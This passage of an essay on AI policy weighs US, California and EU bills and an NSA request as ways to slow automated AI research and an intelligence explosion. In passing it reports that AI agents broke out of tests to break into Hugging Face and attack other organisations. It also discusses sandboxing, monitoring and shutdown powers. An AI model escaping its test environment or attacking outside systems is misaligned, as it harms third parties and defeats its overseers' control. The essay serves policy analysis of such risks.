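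MONITOR would require a licence to release each advanced model, much as a drug company needs approval for a new medicine. This would protect customers but do less to reduce the risk of an intelligence explosion, because a company could still use an unlicensed model for its own research. SAFE AI would address this risk better because its evaluators would also test models before companies use them internally.

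SAFE AI is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, impose on companies "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into building frontier models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

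CAISI could, for example, limit growth in effective compute to ninefold a year, the normal rate in Anthropic's example. A company at double speed would use up its yearly allowance in six months and have to wait out the rest of the year. The limit would be hard to enforce because capability is hard to measure. With estimates as uncertain as METR's, a company could plausibly deny that it had broken the rule. Computing power and spending are easier to count, which is a good reason for the bill to allow limits on those instead.

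The worst problem is that most of SAFE AI would not apply until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, that would be July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher. Even January is optimistic, because SAFE AI is still a discussion draft, Maloy is its only Republican sponsor, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on January 3 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

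Under the legislation outlined in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately be able to issue an emergency order halting a dangerous model in cases of "serious and immediate danger". But if the government's evaluators are among the measures that have to wait, the Secretary would have little independent information during the first 18 months about which model to stop.

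California may move faster. SB 27, a bill introduced there in early December, would apply from April 1, 2027, less than four months later. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes its two main rules for developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. The first would cap the share of their computing power they can use for that research. The second would make them wait a set period after last changing a model before using it to automate AI research. During the wait, they could still test the model, sell it to customers or use it for safety work.

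The waiting rule resembles the delay that Amodei proposed, but it would be legally binding. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, think it could meaningfully slow AI development. The bill would have to pass unusually quickly to meet its own start date.

### What Chan and colleagues would have governments do

The September warning about intelligence explosions included a list of measures, some of which are now in these bills. Chan and colleagues want auditors to work inside frontier companies, which would have to report how much of their AI research they have automated, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending. The companies would also have to disclose whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. This matters because people could remain formally in charge while approving whatever the AI recommends.

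SAFE AI would provide the auditors. The closest match for the reporting is a separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external auditors. That is far quicker than any of the bills, but auditors hired by the companies may be less independent than government evaluators.

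Chan and colleagues also propose a limit on how fast capabilities can advance. They would combine it with safety requirements that developers must meet to continue development at all, and with a way to monitor and shut down the riskiest experiments. AI research would have to take place in isolated environments, such as networks with no internet connection. If such isolation had been in place and had worked, agents could not have reached Hugging Face from a test.

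The easiest item on their list is a set of emergency plans for a major AI-driven cyberattack or biological incident, mass job losses, an international crisis, or the loss of control over a very capable system. A government can write these plans without waiting for a legislature. They would set out who makes decisions, whom to call, and which computers the government can order a company to switch off. But a plan can't create legal authority, so the government would probably still need a statute to shut down an experiment.

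### Five months from a break-in to a possible investigation

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is discussing, so its response to the summer's incidents is a fair test of how fast a prepared regulator acts. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said Claude had attacked three other organisations during testing. On August 2, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of such models.

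Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on October 9 that the first requests had gone out. They covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

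On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation could end in a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

| Step | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
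| OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | July |
| Commission gains enforcement powers | August 2 |
| Virkkunen confirms the first requests for information | October 9 |
| Formal investigations may open | December, or January 2027 |

The Commission sent formal questions less than ten weeks after August 2, which is respectable for a regulator with new powers. This also supports preparing early, because without the AI Act the Commission could only have kept making informal requests. Even so, the earliest likely start of an investigation was about five months after the disclosure, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra in that time. At twice the old pace, five months would bring ten months' worth of progress, and at ten times the old pace, more than four years' worth.

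The European Commission has quicker tools. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), it can conduct its own evaluation of a model and restrict the model's access to the European market. But keeping a model out of Europe would not stop a company in San Francisco from using the model to build its successor.

The AI Act's exemption for research may matter more than the delay. Both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers doubt that the Act covers internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission lacks authority over the stage of development where an intelligence explosion would happen.

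### The NSA and the code-breaking research

American intelligence officials acted faster, and without a new law, on the narrower danger that AI could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

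On December 3, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The NSA had made the request weeks earlier, before rumours about the discoveries spread online, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and adds that some officials feared China might steal the work. The NSA has since pushed back on these reports, saying it is not slowing AI down, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

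The companies' response is only partly public. In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

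If the reports are right, the government learned of a danger, judged it serious and asked for a halt within a few months, before anyone had used the discovery to do harm. This was easier than stopping an intelligence explosion would be, partly because the companies volunteered the information and the NSA already employed people who could understand it. The research was also a small part of the companies' business, so pausing it would have cost them little compared with pausing the automation of AI research.

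The government also had a remedy ready. The weaknesses don't affect newer encryption standards, which US officials had finished in 2024 to protect against future quantum computers. Because these standards already existed, the NSA could tell companies what to switch to when it issued a public warning at the start of December. Replacing encryption across the internet will still take years.

However, neither the public nor a rival company can check whether a developer complied with a request, and no law sets the consequences of refusing. VandeHei reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than people know, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and mostly approves of it. A secret process can move quickly partly because nobody can appeal to a court or ask why one company's model passed and another's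 failed. MONITOR would put a similar process into law, which would probably make it slower and fairer.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but argues against pausing or slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Her objection is strong for encryption, where people have to know which codes are weak before they can replace them. It applies less well to automated AI research, where publishing the methods would mainly help others speed up.

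### Whether early rules fix the wrong targets

The best argument for waiting is that lawmakers who act early often regulate the wrong thing. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the European Union had already drafted its AI Act when chatbots like ChatGPT became popular, and it had to rush to add rules for them. The research exemption may be a similar mistake, since it was reasonable when experiments stayed in the laboratory but became a problem once they could break into other companies' computers.

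Thresholds based on computing power have also become less effective. The July version of FRONTIER covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But a fixed threshold can miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient, as it did for Anthropic's 2026 models. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. He thought its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, but he also wrote in his veto message that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

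Waiting to regulate also has drawbacks. California had to start again after the veto, and SB 53 took effect about 15 months later with weaker requirements. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, argue that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They want the government, not the companies, to set those standards.

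A legislature can avoid much of the problem by giving regulators powers instead of writing numerical limits into law. SAFE AI, for example, would let CAISI set the limits on growth later, when it knows more about which measurements are reliable. The emergency order doesn't depend on a threshold that an engineer could design around. If the danger never appears, an unused power does little harm, whereas a badly chosen cap restricts companies from the day it takes effect.

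However, broad powers are easier to misuse. An official who can halt any model can favour a friendly company or give in to a powerful one. Broad powers also don't ensure that officials act quickly. The Commission had strong powers from August but still spent the autumn collecting documents. To act within days, a regulator would need staff inside the companies, agreed measurements and a legal order drafted before the emergency, and arranging these takes longer than signing the order.

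State laws are another safeguard against a bad federal rule, because a state can correct what Congress gets wrong. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Great American AI Act would still stop states from regulating model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that this could conflict with some of California's new proposals. If AI progress doubled in speed, those three years would bring as much progress as six years at the old pace, and only Congress could fix the law if it had chosen the wrong targets.
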